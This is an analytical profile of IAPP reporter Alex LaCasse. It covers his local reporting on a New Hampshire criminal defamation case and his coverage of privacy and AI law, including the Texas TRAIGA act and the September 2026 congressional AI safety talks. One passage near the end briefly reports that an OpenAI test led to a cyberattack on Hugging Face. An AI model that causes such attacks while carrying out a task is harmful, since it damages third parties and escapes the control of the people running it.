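# Alex LaCasse, IAPP reporter on privacy and AI law

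## Who is Alex LaCasse, and what did he do before joining the IAPP?

Alex LaCasse is a journalist who covers privacy and artificial intelligence law for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work to ensure that organisations handle personal data, and increasingly AI, legally. He has written for its news service since about early 2022. Before that, he reported for local newspapers in New Hampshire and Maine. The IAPP still credited him as a staff writer on 10 September 2026, when it published his article *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

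### The IAPP and its news service

Besides publishing news, the IAPP certifies and trains privacy professionals and runs conferences for them. Its readers are mostly practitioners, such as company privacy officers or lawyers working out whether a new state law applies to a client. Its *Resources* page has trackers of US state bills on privacy and AI governance (the laws, standards and company rules that control how AI systems are built and used) and a compliance guide to the European Union's AI Act. Some of this material is only for paying members.

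The IAPP's flagship publication, by its own description, is *The Privacy Advisor*, which carries original reporting on legal developments, analysis of rules and advice on running a privacy team. The IAPP calls the *Daily Dashboard* a clipping service, a selection of the day's privacy news for people too busy to look for it. Regional digests do the same for Canada, Europe, Latin America, the United States and the Asia-Pacific. *Privacy Tracker* covers legislation, and *Privacy Tech* covers privacy-protecting technology.

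LaCasse writes for most of these. According to the IAPP's staff page, *Alex LaCasse*, he produces content for the *Daily Dashboard* and four of the regional digests, and contributes original articles to *The Privacy Advisor*. His digest work is hard to trace because the long list of contributions under his biography has no entries for the *Daily Dashboard* or the regional digests. Readers can judge his work only by the signed articles and weekly news roundups.

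The IAPP describes itself as "policy neutral" in an editor's note that it attaches to opinion pieces. In the note, it explains that it publishes opinion so that members can hear a wide range of views. One piece with the note is *A view from DC* of 4 December 2026, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's column on proposals to regulate the speed of AI development. Zweifel-Keegan is the IAPP's managing director in Washington, so without the note a reader could easily take his column for the organisation's own position.

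The statement covers the IAPP as an institution, which takes no side on a bill but lets its columnists take one. The statement is not a code of conduct for reporters, although a reader might reasonably expect a policy-neutral body's news pages to be neutral too. LaCasse's September 2026 article has neither an opinion label nor the editor's note at the top, which suggests that the IAPP treats it as ordinary news.

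### Newspapers, internships and fellowships

LaCasse studied journalism at Northeastern University in Boston, with minors in international affairs and communications. According to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s profile, *Alexander LaCasse*, he interned as a sports writer at the *Portsmouth Herald* in New Hampshire, and on photography and gear at *Backpacker* magazine, before coming to the *Monitor* as an intern in 2015. On its Social First desk, he blogged about stories trending on social media and how news outlets were reporting them. His IAPP biography says only that he has written for the *Monitor*, which could suggest a longer association.

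The same sentence of the biography also lists *USA Today*, but the IAPP gives no dates or subjects for that work, and LaCasse does not identify any piece in his portfolio as written for the paper. The credit may well be accurate, but the biography is the only evidence for it.

Most of his known newspaper work was for Seacoast Media Group, a local publisher whose titles include the *Portsmouth Herald*, the weekly *Exeter News-Letter* and the website Seacoastonline.com. Neither his staff page nor his portfolio lists his start date there. Todd Bookman reported in *Model Citizen?*, for New Hampshire Public Radio (NHPR), that LaCasse covered Kittery, a town in southern Maine, until May 2018, when the company moved him to Exeter, New Hampshire.

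LaCasse's portfolio is a selection of seven pieces, without publication dates. For one, he interviewed investigators and others who remembered the disappearance of Tammy Belanger, an eight-year-old who vanished on her way to school in Exeter in November 1984. He wrote it for the 35th anniversary, which places it in late 2019. Two others are a first-person recollection of the week in March 2020 when Covid-19 closed much of American public life and a short history of the two letters Gandhi wrote to Hitler. An article on the carbon footprint of browser cookies dates from his time at the IAPP. The remaining three stories cover one court case.

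He also lists two fellowships. The New England First Amendment Coalition (NEFAC), a group of lawyers, journalists, academics and others who defend press freedom and public access to government, chose him as one of 23 fellows for its 2020 institute. The institute ran from 26 September to 3 October, was free for fellows, and taught investigative reporting and freedom of information law, which lets citizens and reporters demand government records (NEFAC, 2020). The teachers included Walter V. Robinson of *The Boston Globe*. The course was intensive and selective. In the programme for its *15th Annual First Amendment Institute* (2025), NEFAC asks applicants for at least two years of professional reporting experience and requires fellows to share what they learn with their colleagues.

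The other fellowship came from the National Press Foundation, a non-profit that trains journalists. The IAPP's staff page does not list the fellowship's year or subject, and LaCasse's portfolio does not mention the fellowship.

### The Exeter defamation case

The court case in his portfolio began with one of his own articles. For his first assignment in Exeter, LaCasse wrote a feature about the retirement of a long-serving police officer, and the *Exeter News-Letter* led its weekly edition with it. Robert Frese, a local man, commented online under a pseudonym that the officer was the dirtiest cop he had ever met. LaCasse told Bookman that the paper had barely reached its subscribers when the police chief asked for the comment to be taken down. The newspaper removed it, Frese posted it again, and the newspaper removed it again. Frese then emailed LaCasse to say he had been arrested for the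 comments.

According to First Amendment Watch (2018), police had charged Frese with criminal defamation on 23 May 2018 over a comment accusing the chief, William Shupe, of covering up for a dirty cop. In disputes over reputation, the injured person usually sues for money, but New Hampshire is one of the states that also allow the authorities to prosecute. Under its statute, the speaker must know that the statement is false and that it will tend to bring public hatred, contempt or ridicule on a living person.

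The offence is minor, with a fine of up to $1,200 and no possibility of jail. Because jail is impossible, a defendant has no right to a jury or to a lawyer at public expense. Local police in New Hampshire can also bring such charges themselves, without a prosecutor's approval, so the Exeter department that Frese had insulted could both arrest him and take him to court.

The police soon dropped the charge. The state attorney general's office had reviewed the file and concluded that they had lacked probable cause, because there was no evidence that Frese knew his statements were false. Bookman pointed out that Frese had no proof of corruption either, but he seems to have believed what he wrote, and the statute does not criminalize sincere mistakes. Frese threatened to sue for wrongful arrest, and the department settled for $17,500.

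In 2012, police in Hudson, another New Hampshire town, had charged Frese under the same statute for Craigslist posts about a life coach. He pleaded guilty without a lawyer, and the court fined him $1,488 and conditionally suspended most of it. After two arrests, he said he feared a third. On 18 December 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of New Hampshire filed a federal lawsuit on his behalf to have the statute struck down. LaCasse's report on that filing is the earliest of the three stories about the case in his portfolio.

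The suit began as a vagueness claim. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and give police enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The ACLU argued that people differ about what exposes someone to contempt, and that the statute made this worse by counting any professional or social group as "the public", however small the group or odd its opinions. Police control over prosecutions increased the risk that officers would use the law against their critics.

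Frese's lawyers later added a broader claim, that under the First Amendment defamation should not be a crime at all. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court had allowed criminal penalties for false statements about public officials if the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The lawyers knew their claim could not succeed in the lower courts, because only the Supreme Court could reverse that decision.

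On 25 October 2019, Judge Joseph Laplante of the federal district court refused the state's request to dismiss the suit. In a passage that NHPR quoted, he wrote that the collapse of a weak prosecution like Frese's did not remove the risk that the statute's wording gave officials too much discretion. On 12 January 2021, he dismissed the amended suit for failing to state a valid claim. The ACLU appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, and LaCasse reported on the appeal.

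He also covered the oral argument there, which NHPR's report on the same hearing, *Following the arrest of an Exeter man* (2021), dates to 28 October 2021. The *Concord Monitor* ran the opening of LaCasse's story, *ACLU-NH argues it shouldn't be a crime to criticize Exeter police*. He begins with the ACLU's side, describing a fight for Frese's right to accuse the former chief without fear of punishment. Two paragraphs later he notes that Frese made the accusation without evidence. He also reports what a reader following the litigation would need to know: the ACLU wanted the judges to send the case back to the district court, where the group had been unable to obtain records of criminal defamation convictions from around the state.

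LaCasse was involved in these events himself. His feature had provoked the comments, his employer had deleted them, and the defendant had written to him directly. He was open about this with Bookman, who interviewed him as a witness. LaCasse said Frese had "kind of almost become this martyr for the First Amendment", but declined to say whether that was a good thing.

The First Circuit ruled for the state on 8 November 2022. In *Frese v. Formella*, Judge Howard (2022) held for the panel that the First Amendment claim failed under *Garrison*. On vagueness, he reasoned that New Hampshire courts had applied much the same definition of defamation for over a century, that the definition depends on how a reasonable person would understand the words, and that the law is narrowed further by requiring the speaker to know the statement is false. Howard wrote that if the police had arrested Frese without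 reason to think he was lying, they had wronged him, but that the wrong had little to do with any vagueness in the statute.

Judge Thompson agreed that precedent bound the court but still attacked the law. She observed that loose talk is everywhere and prosecutions are rare, so in practice whether gossip is treated as a crime depends on who takes offence and decides to press charges. A person who is later cleared may already have suffered much of the harm. Frese's case supports both judges to some extent. The knowledge requirement did get the charge dropped, but only after an arrest, a public controversy and the attorney general's intervention.

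The ACLU asked the Supreme Court to take the case in March 2023, according to its summary, *Frese v. Formella*. The justices declined on 2 October 2023, which ended the litigation and left the statute in force. LaCasse's portfolio stories cover the filing, the appeal and the argument but not the outcome; he had changed jobs by the time the First Circuit ruled.

### When he joined the IAPP

The IAPP's staff page gives no hiring date, so early 2022 is an estimate based on his bylines. The oldest items on the page are undated, but they come just before his reports from the IAPP's Global Privacy Summit in spring 2022. His account of the First Circuit hearing suggests he was still reporting for Seacoast Media Group at the end of October 2021, so he probably moved between then and spring 2022.

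Other IAPP journalists came from the same local press. Jennifer Bryant worked at Seacoast Media Group for more than 12 years as a reporter and editor, according to her IAPP biography. Joe Duball, the IAPP's news editor, was a newspaper sports journalist for six years, including three at the *New Hampshire Union Leader*, according to his staff page. LaCasse's first pieces for the IAPP included interviews with its members and a conversation with Dmytro Korchynskyi, a Ukrainian.

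## What has he covered at the IAPP since 2022?

LaCasse has written mostly about privacy law, and increasingly about AI law, in the United States, Canada and Europe. The fullest list of his work, on his IAPP staff page, has 118 titles from early 2022 to about spring 2024. Only three are about US state law.

### The contributions list

| Kind of article | Titles |
|---|---|
| Weekly global news roundups | 47 |
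| Interviews with IAPP members | 12 |
| Vendor and product news | 11 |
| Reports from IAPP conferences | 7 |
| Other articles, mostly on law and policy | 41 |

The roundups make up two-fifths of the list but involved little original reporting. Each one gathers a week's privacy news into short items, some with links to longer articles by IAPP staff. The IAPP's *Global News Roundup* (2022) for 14 to 20 June links to LaCasse's article on a new Canadian bill, Duball's account of a hearing on a federal US privacy bill, and a report by Jedidiah Bracy, the IAPP's editorial director, on British data protection reform. LaCasse compiled a roundup most weeks from late May 2022 to early June 2023, and his list includes none after that.

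The vendor news covers events at companies that sell privacy software, such as Osano's purchase of a competitor, WireWheel. Four of the conference reports come from the IAPP's Global Privacy Summit and three from its Canadian Privacy Symposium. Two other titles are about the IAPP's annual awards and its new training course in AI governance, and at least one article on law reports on an online IAPP panel. LaCasse was therefore covering something his employer ran in at least ten cases, though the conference reports are mainly about what outside speakers said.

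The other 41 include two articles on the renewal of American surveillance powers, one on a fine for WhatsApp in Ireland and one on transfers of personal data from Europe to the United States. At least nine titles across the whole list concern Canadian law or companies or come from the Canadian conference, three times as many as for all the US states combined.

Twenty of his titles are about AI, only four of them from 2022. Excluding roundups, about a fifth of his titles up to June 2023 are about AI, and more than a third after that. The increase is clear enough, though titles are a rough measure because an article on a privacy bill may also deal with AI.

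### AI bills, standards and hearings

AI first appears on the list in June 2022, when LaCasse (2022) reported on Bill C-27 in *Canada introduces new federal privacy and AI legislation*. Ministers had presented the bill to Parliament on 16 June. Most of it was about privacy. It would have replaced the country's main private-sector privacy law and created a tribunal to fine companies that broke the new one. The maximum penalty was 5% of global revenue or $25 million, whichever was greater. The AI part would have made companies that build high-impact systems identify and reduce possible harm and bias, and a new commissioner could have ordered outside audits.

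LaCasse quoted the two ministers responsible for the bill, François-Philippe Champagne and David Lametti. He included no reaction from companies or privacy campaigners, which is not unusual in a first report. He wrote about the bill at least twice more in 2023, once on a parliamentary hearing about its AI provisions. The bill had not become law when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so it lapsed.

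In July 2022, his article *Proposed EU AI Act blurs lines between AI developers and data processors* covered an online IAPP panel on how the European Union's draft AI Act would fit with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, complained that a company with a data breach would have to send separate notices to two regulators, one under each law.

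Nathalie Laneret, of the advertising technology company Criteo, was more worried about who would be responsible for what. The GDPR divides duties between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle it on their behalf. The draft AI Act instead assigned duties to providers, deployers and distributors. Laneret added that a company's role under the GDPR could change between training a model and using it, and that some models keep learning from new data while in use.

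The third panellist, Jetty Tielemans of the IAPP, said the draft would let AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, without the consent that the GDPR required. LaCasse reported this without noting that consent is only one of ten grounds on which the GDPR permits such processing, so his report made the two laws seem more different than they were.

Zenner hoped for a final text by the end of 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, which LaCasse also covered, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The Act's overlap with the GDPR has taken longer to sort out. In 2026, according to the IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, guidelines on the overlap were still to come, while an amending law had given companies more room to process personal data to detect and correct bias.

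The United States had no comparable bill, so LaCasse's first American AI stories of 2023 were about voluntary standards and hearings. On 26 January, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI systems. LaCasse reported in *US NIST publishes AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that the agency had spent 15 months on it and taken comments from more than 240 interested parties. He quoted NIST director Laurie Locascio, Alondra Nelson of the White House science office, and deputy secretary of commerce Don Graves, who wondered whether small companies would be able to use the framework.

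LaCasse also quoted two people from outside government who had appeared at the launch. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce liked the framework because it was optional, which would let small firms adopt it gradually without fear of penalties. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a good start but too general. She gave the example of software that screens job applicants, where everyone from the developer to the employer would need to know what the rules meant for them. NIST later added more specific guidance on generative AI. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), it published a profile of that technology's particular risks in July 2024, with suggested actions for each organisation to adapt to its own goals.

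At the Canadian conference in May 2023, LaCasse covered a speech in which Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, announced that regulators in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta would join his investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The investigation had begun in April with a complaint that the company was collecting, using and disclosing personal information without consent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC to investigate ChatGPT jointly with provincial privacy authorities* (2023). LaCasse reported for the IAPP (2023) that the regulators would examine, among other things, whether OpenAI had obtained consent and was using the information for an appropriate purpose. He quoted only Dufresne, who said OpenAI was cooperating.

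Four of LaCasse's articles from the second half of 2023 are about congressional hearings on AI. On 25 July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), a subcommittee led by Senator Richard Blumenthal heard from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. LaCasse's account for the IAPP, *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*, focuses much more on catastrophic risk than his earlier AI articles do.

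Bengio told the senators that human-level AI might arrive within a few years, and that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue system perhaps a hundredfold. Russell wanted licences, compulsory third-party testing, an off switch for every model, and recalls of systems that broke the rules. Amodei argued that all this would be mere rubber-stamping unless the government could measure how dangerous a model was.

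LaCasse wrote that the witnesses generally agreed on the need for a new federal AI agency, but his quotation from Amodei doesn't fit this well. Amodei had no preference between creating an agency and giving existing ones more power, as long as somebody tested the models and Congress acted fast.

In *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*, Duball and LaCasse covered two simultaneous hearings on 12 September 2023. At one, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley promoted a plan to license high-risk AI development, create an independent oversight body, and hold developers liable for harm caused by their products. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported it. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought that transparency rules and industry-led schemes were half measures, and that lawmakers should be ready to ban the most dangerous systems.

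At the other hearing, Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade group BSA, discussed the NIST framework that LaCasse had covered in January. Her members backed it, but she wanted Congress to make risk assessments compulsory. Several senators were unhappy to be discussing AI when Congress had still not passed a privacy law. Jerry Moran found it "a bit annoying," and Marsha Blackburn wanted privacy to come first.

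Blumenthal told the hearing that regulation was certain and that he aimed to introduce a bill by the end of the year. Nearly two years later, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2025) wrote in *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, that serious federal efforts had stalled and that Congress was unlikely to pass a substantial AI bill. The states were passing their own laws instead.

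### Colorado and California privacy law

All three of LaCasse's listed articles on state law are about privacy rather than AI. The first (IAPP, 2022) covers a speech by Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, at the Global Privacy Summit that April. Weiser said that state privacy laws were second best to a federal one, but that the federal government was not working. He said he would enforce the new Colorado Privacy Act most firmly against companies that deliberately ignored it, and would talk to companies that had made honest mistakes before taking action against them.

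This was useful to privacy officers with customers in Colorado, as was Weiser's warning that large nonprofits, such as hospitals, would also have to comply, which other states had not required. The law took effect in July 2023, not at the beginning of the year as LaCasse reported. The Colorado Attorney General had filed the final rules in March and announced the start of enforcement on 12 July.

Two days after that announcement, the California Privacy Protection Agency told its board about a new online complaint form. LaCasse's *CPPA debuts new CPRA complaint form* explained how the form worked, including that anyone making a sworn complaint must give contact details and risks prosecution for perjury if it is false. The agency had received 13 complaints in the first week or so. LaCasse repeated the percentages staff gave the board, which were 77% sworn (ten complaints) and 54% from Californians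 (seven). So few complaints could not show much about what worried Californians. Everyone he quoted worked for the agency or sat on its board.

Two months later, LaCasse (2023) drew on a wider range of sources in *California Legislature passes Delete Act regulating data brokers*. The article covered a bill to let residents ask every registered data broker to delete their personal information with a single request. Data brokers are businesses that collect and sell information about people, and California had nearly 500 of them. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, said it would close a gap in existing law, which let consumers make brokers delete only information collected directly from the consumers.

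LaCasse gave the bill's opponents at least as much space as its supporters. Chris Oswald of the Association of National Advertisers predicted that the bill would increase fraud by making it harder for businesses to verify identities, and that the deletion system would cost about 20 times its budget. Alysa Hutnik, a privacy lawyer, called the bill a "sledgehammer approach" because it covered non-sensitive information. Tom Kemp, who supported the bill and had advised lawmakers on it, feared that brokers would sell data about abortions. LaCasse disclosed that Kemp also invested in companies that offer data deletion services.

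Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Delete Act on 10 October 2023, according to Eric He's Politico article *California’s Delete Act builds on previous landmark data privacy legislation* (2023). The deletion system opened on 1 January 2026. By May, more than 285,000 Californians were using it, according to *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line in Illinois, Connecticut and New York* (2026), by LaCasse's colleagues Duball and White.

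### Since spring 2024

The newest titles on LaCasse's list date from about spring 2024, but at least two later articles that aren't on it have his byline: one from June 2025 on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), and one from September 2026 on Congress and California. His list probably hasn't been updated, since the one on Jennifer Bryant's IAPP page continues into 2025. It includes only three titles on state law, so he wrote little about the states up to spring 2024, but it doesn't cover what he has written since.

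His colleagues have written a good deal about state AI law. In August 2025, Caitlin Andrews's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* (2025) previewed the fight over Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems, which was due to take effect the following February. She interviewed a lawyer who followed the negotiations and the head of the state's chamber of commerce, who admitted that the law's opponents could not agree on what to change. Weiser's office declined her request for comment on the legislation. Andrews has since left the IAPP.

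Bracy and Duball covered the proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In May 2025, Bracy reported on its progress, with help from Andrews, in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. In June, Duball collected the states' objections for the IAPP. He interviewed Kemp, among others, who was by then executive director of the California agency that runs the deletion system. He also quoted earlier remarks to the IAPP about TRAIGA by Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas state representative.

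These articles are too few to work out each reporter's share of the coverage, but they show that several IAPP reporters cover state AI law. LaCasse covered Texas, Andrews covered Colorado, and in 2026 Duball and Lexie White, a staff writer, covered three states in a single article. They reported that Illinois legislators had passed a bill that would require developers of the most capable AI models to undergo a yearly outside audit, the first such requirement in any state. New York had put new online safety rules for children into its budget. Connecticut's governor had signed a broad AI law, along with registration rules for data brokers modelled on the California act that LaCasse had covered in 2023.

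## How does he report on AI laws, and does he take a position on them?

LaCasse does not appear to have published an opinion on any AI law. In his articles, he reports what legislators, lawyers and officials think. He did his own interviews for a June 2025 article on Texas. His September 2026 article on Congress and California relies on other outlets' stories and official documents, and has fewer mistakes.

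### The Texas law

Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA, or House Bill 149, on 22 June 2025. LaCasse's IAPP article on it draws on interviews with Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the Texas House, and Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins.

Capriglione compared the law with the Colorado AI Act of 2024, saying that Colorado regulated high-risk uses of AI, while Texas wanted to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. In practice, much of the difference is about intent. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. If hiring software rejected far more older applicants than younger ones, Texas would have to show that someone intended that result. The Colorado test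 focused on impact, according to *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper.

Brown told LaCasse that this "intent element" would limit the law's effect on private companies, and that the law would affect government agencies most. LaCasse paraphrased this element too loosely. He wrote that a company would have to have disregarded key requirements of the law, which a careless company might do without meaning to discriminate.

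LaCasse reported that state agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Capriglione expected each agency to write its own policy on acceptable use. LaCasse did not mention that health care providers have a similar duty towards patients when they use AI in treatment. On its face, that rule covers private hospitals and clinics regardless of intent, so some of the IAPP's readers needed to know about it. He also left out a ban on social scoring, in which a government body rates people on their behaviour or characteristics and treats them worse for it.

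TRAIGA also creates a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without the usual licences. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it, and a new AI council only advises. The state waives licensing and other rules for companies in the sandbox, but TRAIGA's own prohibitions still apply, and the attorney general can sue over violations. LaCasse, however, placed the sandbox inside the council and wrote that companies could test models there without fear of violating the law.

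LaCasse called Texas the fourth state with a cross-sectoral AI law (one that applies across industries), after California, Colorado and Utah. DLA Piper counted it as the third, leaving out California, which by then had several AI laws but no single broad one. Either count is defensible, though LaCasse did not explain his.

### Penalties and the insurance example

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA. The attorney general must first notify the company, which then has 60 days to fix the violation, document the repair and make any necessary changes to its internal policies. LaCasse explained the 60-day period and the ban on private lawsuits correctly. But he also wrote that a company that missed the deadline could be fined $80,000 to $200,000 per violation, and he quoted those figures as the statute's wording. In the signed act, that range applies only to violations that a court finds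 uncurable.

| Situation | LaCasse's article | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Curable violation, not fixed in time | $80,000 to $200,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Uncurable violation | No separate figure | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Continuing violation | No figure | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |
| Fine from a licensing agency | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000, but only after a finding of violation and a recommendation from the attorney general |

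He seems to have quoted an old draft. His wording matches the bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in March 2025, which let the attorney general impose administrative fines directly. By April, a legislative committee had replaced these fines with civil penalties that depend on a court's findings. But the draft also reserved the higher range for uncurable violations, so quoting it doesn't explain the whole mistake.

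Capriglione asked LaCasse to imagine an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied home insurance to 5,000 people, and said the company could be liable for each denial. At the penalty rates in LaCasse's article, the total would be between $400 million and $1 billion, but at the rate for curable violations it would be $50 million to $60 million.

Under the signed act, the insurer would probably owe nothing. A mistaken denial is a violation only if somebody intended a result that the law forbids. The discrimination ban also exempts insurers' services if the company is already subject to insurance laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. That exemption was missing from the March bill but present by April. Another law firm's note, Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), mentions it.

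LaCasse made clear that the example was hypothetical and came from Capriglione. He also reported that the sponsor said the law was not meant to punish companies acting in good faith. Even so, a compliance officer at an insurer could easily have been alarmed for no reason.

The same officer would have wanted to know about a defence LaCasse did not describe. In Texas, a company is not liable if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST's framework is still optional, as it was when LaCasse covered it in 2023, but following it now gives a company a better chance in court there.

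### The state AI law moratorium

When LaCasse wrote, Congress had not yet decided on the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House had put it in its budget bill. According to DLA Piper, the Senate's draft would instead deny federal broadband money to states that regulated AI.

Capriglione opposed the moratorium. He thought the proposals were too vague and too restrictive, could stop towns from approving data centres, and would lead to "thousands of court cases". He also doubted Congress would soon pass anything good enough to protect Texans. Brown thought no version of TRAIGA could survive the moratorium, and that Texas might have scaled the bill back partly to persuade Congress to drop the idea. He did not say whether he supported the moratorium.

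The dates do not fit Brown's suggestion well. According to Davis Polk, the first draft, from December 2024, resembled the Colorado law, and legislators cut it back after President Trump issued an executive order in January 2025 against burdensome rules on AI. The March bill already had the intent test. The moratorium did not emerge until May, and Capriglione told LaCasse that most of the work on TRAIGA was finished by then. LaCasse reported both accounts without pointing out the conflict or mentioning that Capriglione, who was keen to distinguish his law from Colorado's, had started with a similar draft.

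LaCasse described Texas as "forging ahead" in spite of Congress, but Abbott was more cautious. In a message filed with the signed bill, Abbott explained that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would eventually be. If Congress did ban enforcement, he wanted state agencies to do whatever was necessary to keep their federal funding. LaCasse does not mention the message in his article.

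On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Congress passed the budget bill without it. TRAIGA came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. LaCasse had expected the Colorado AI Act, which Capriglione had compared TRAIGA with, to follow a month later, but Colorado's legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026 and then replaced it that year.

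### Congress and California in September 2026

By September 2026, the debate had moved from discrimination and disclosure to whether developers could control their most capable systems, known as frontier models. In July, a test by OpenAI had led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse surveyed the political response that same week, on 10 September. Although his headline is about autonomous cyberattacks, he says little about how the July attack happened.

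He led with news from that morning. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) had reported for the news website Semafor that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Anonymous sources told Semafor that the bill was the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the November elections.

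LaCasse linked the talks to OpenAI's lobbying. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had just published a plan calling for mandatory national safety rules, supportive state laws and shared industry standards. It also called for global standards, even if they slowed the technology down. Punchbowl News had seen an email in which OpenAI urged congressional offices to act. LaCasse quoted the plan and the email, but he didn't quote anyone who might have questioned what OpenAI stood to gain.

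California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two AI safety bills. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models. LaCasse gives a date of 1 January 2028, but his sentence could mean either the agency's deadline or the last release date for the models concerned. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits the law covers.

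LaCasse pointed out that neither law requires a "kill switch", a way for the developer to shut a model down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in Congress, wanted federal law to require one.

Senator Josh Hawley was preparing a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. He sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 16 questions to answer by 1 October and called the company's conduct "reckless". LaCasse included no reply from OpenAI to that criticism.

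He seems to have interviewed nobody for the article. He credits Semafor for four developments, Axios for two, and Punchbowl News and Politico for one each, naming the outlet each time so readers can tell what he knows at second hand. He also links to the governor's announcement, the texts of the bills, Lehane's post and a social media post by Lieu. *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* covers a public event, a joint hearing on hackers' use of new technology, but the Senate talks were private, and he had only Semafor's anonymous sources for them.

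### What happened to the proposals

Those sources were too optimistic. By the next morning, Gold (2026) was reporting in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators differed over how far the bill should go. On 15 September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

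The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those might have included the two laws that Newsom had just signed. On 16 September, consumer and safety groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress (the letter is on the Americans for Responsible Innovation website; ARI, 2026).

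On the same day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed this two weeks later. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. OpenAI's appeal for quick action had also failed, at least for the time being. LaCasse had been more cautious than Semafor's sources, writing later in his article that the chance of a law before November "may be remote".

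Congress remained interested in AI laws after the elections. On 4 December, Zweifel-Keegan described a new House bill that would make developers report quarterly how far they had automated their own research. In California, the dates for the two new laws are still more than a year away, but Newsom's panel of experts has already proposed additions to the state's rules, including new work for the auditors.

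Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, his partner at the 2023 hearings that LaCasse covered, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on Hawley's own bill by mid-September. Hawley's investigation may not continue in its original form after the elections. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, is about to become chair of the full committee, so Republicans will presumably lose control of Hawley's subcommittee as well. Hassan is planning her own AI hearings, on government tests in which popular chatbots produced feasible plans for attacks.

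### His own views

LaCasse does not state a personal position on AI regulation in any of his known work. None of the titles on his IAPP staff page has an opinion label, and neither the Texas article nor the September one has a policy-neutral note. In *Alex LaCasse talks AI governance with Brenda Leong and Andrew Burt*, an episode of the IAPP's podcast that he guest-hosted, he interviewed a lawyer and a company founder about their work. He does not seem to have been interviewed about his own views. His social media posts may reveal more.

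A reporter can still favour one side through the choice of sources. In the Texas article, Capriglione speaks first and last and gets the most space. Brown is more detached, but he works for a large corporate law firm and holds two IAPP certifications, so he sees the law much as the readers do. LaCasse quoted no consumer or civil rights group, which might well have objected that the intent test does not hold companies liable when their systems discriminate by accident. He did not quote the attorney general's office either, and left Brown to guess how it would enforce the law.

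LaCasse had little opposition to report in the Texas legislature. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and only 17 House members voted against the final version. But he had quoted critics in his article on California's Delete Act.

The September article leans the other way. Nearly everyone in it wants more regulation or more openness about AI safety, including Klobuchar, Hawley, Lieu, Bernie Sanders, OpenAI and the advocacy groups asking the White House to publish its voluntary safety framework. The politicians come from both parties. LaCasse quoted nobody from the Trump administration and nobody who thought the dangers were exaggerated or that new rules would do more harm than good.

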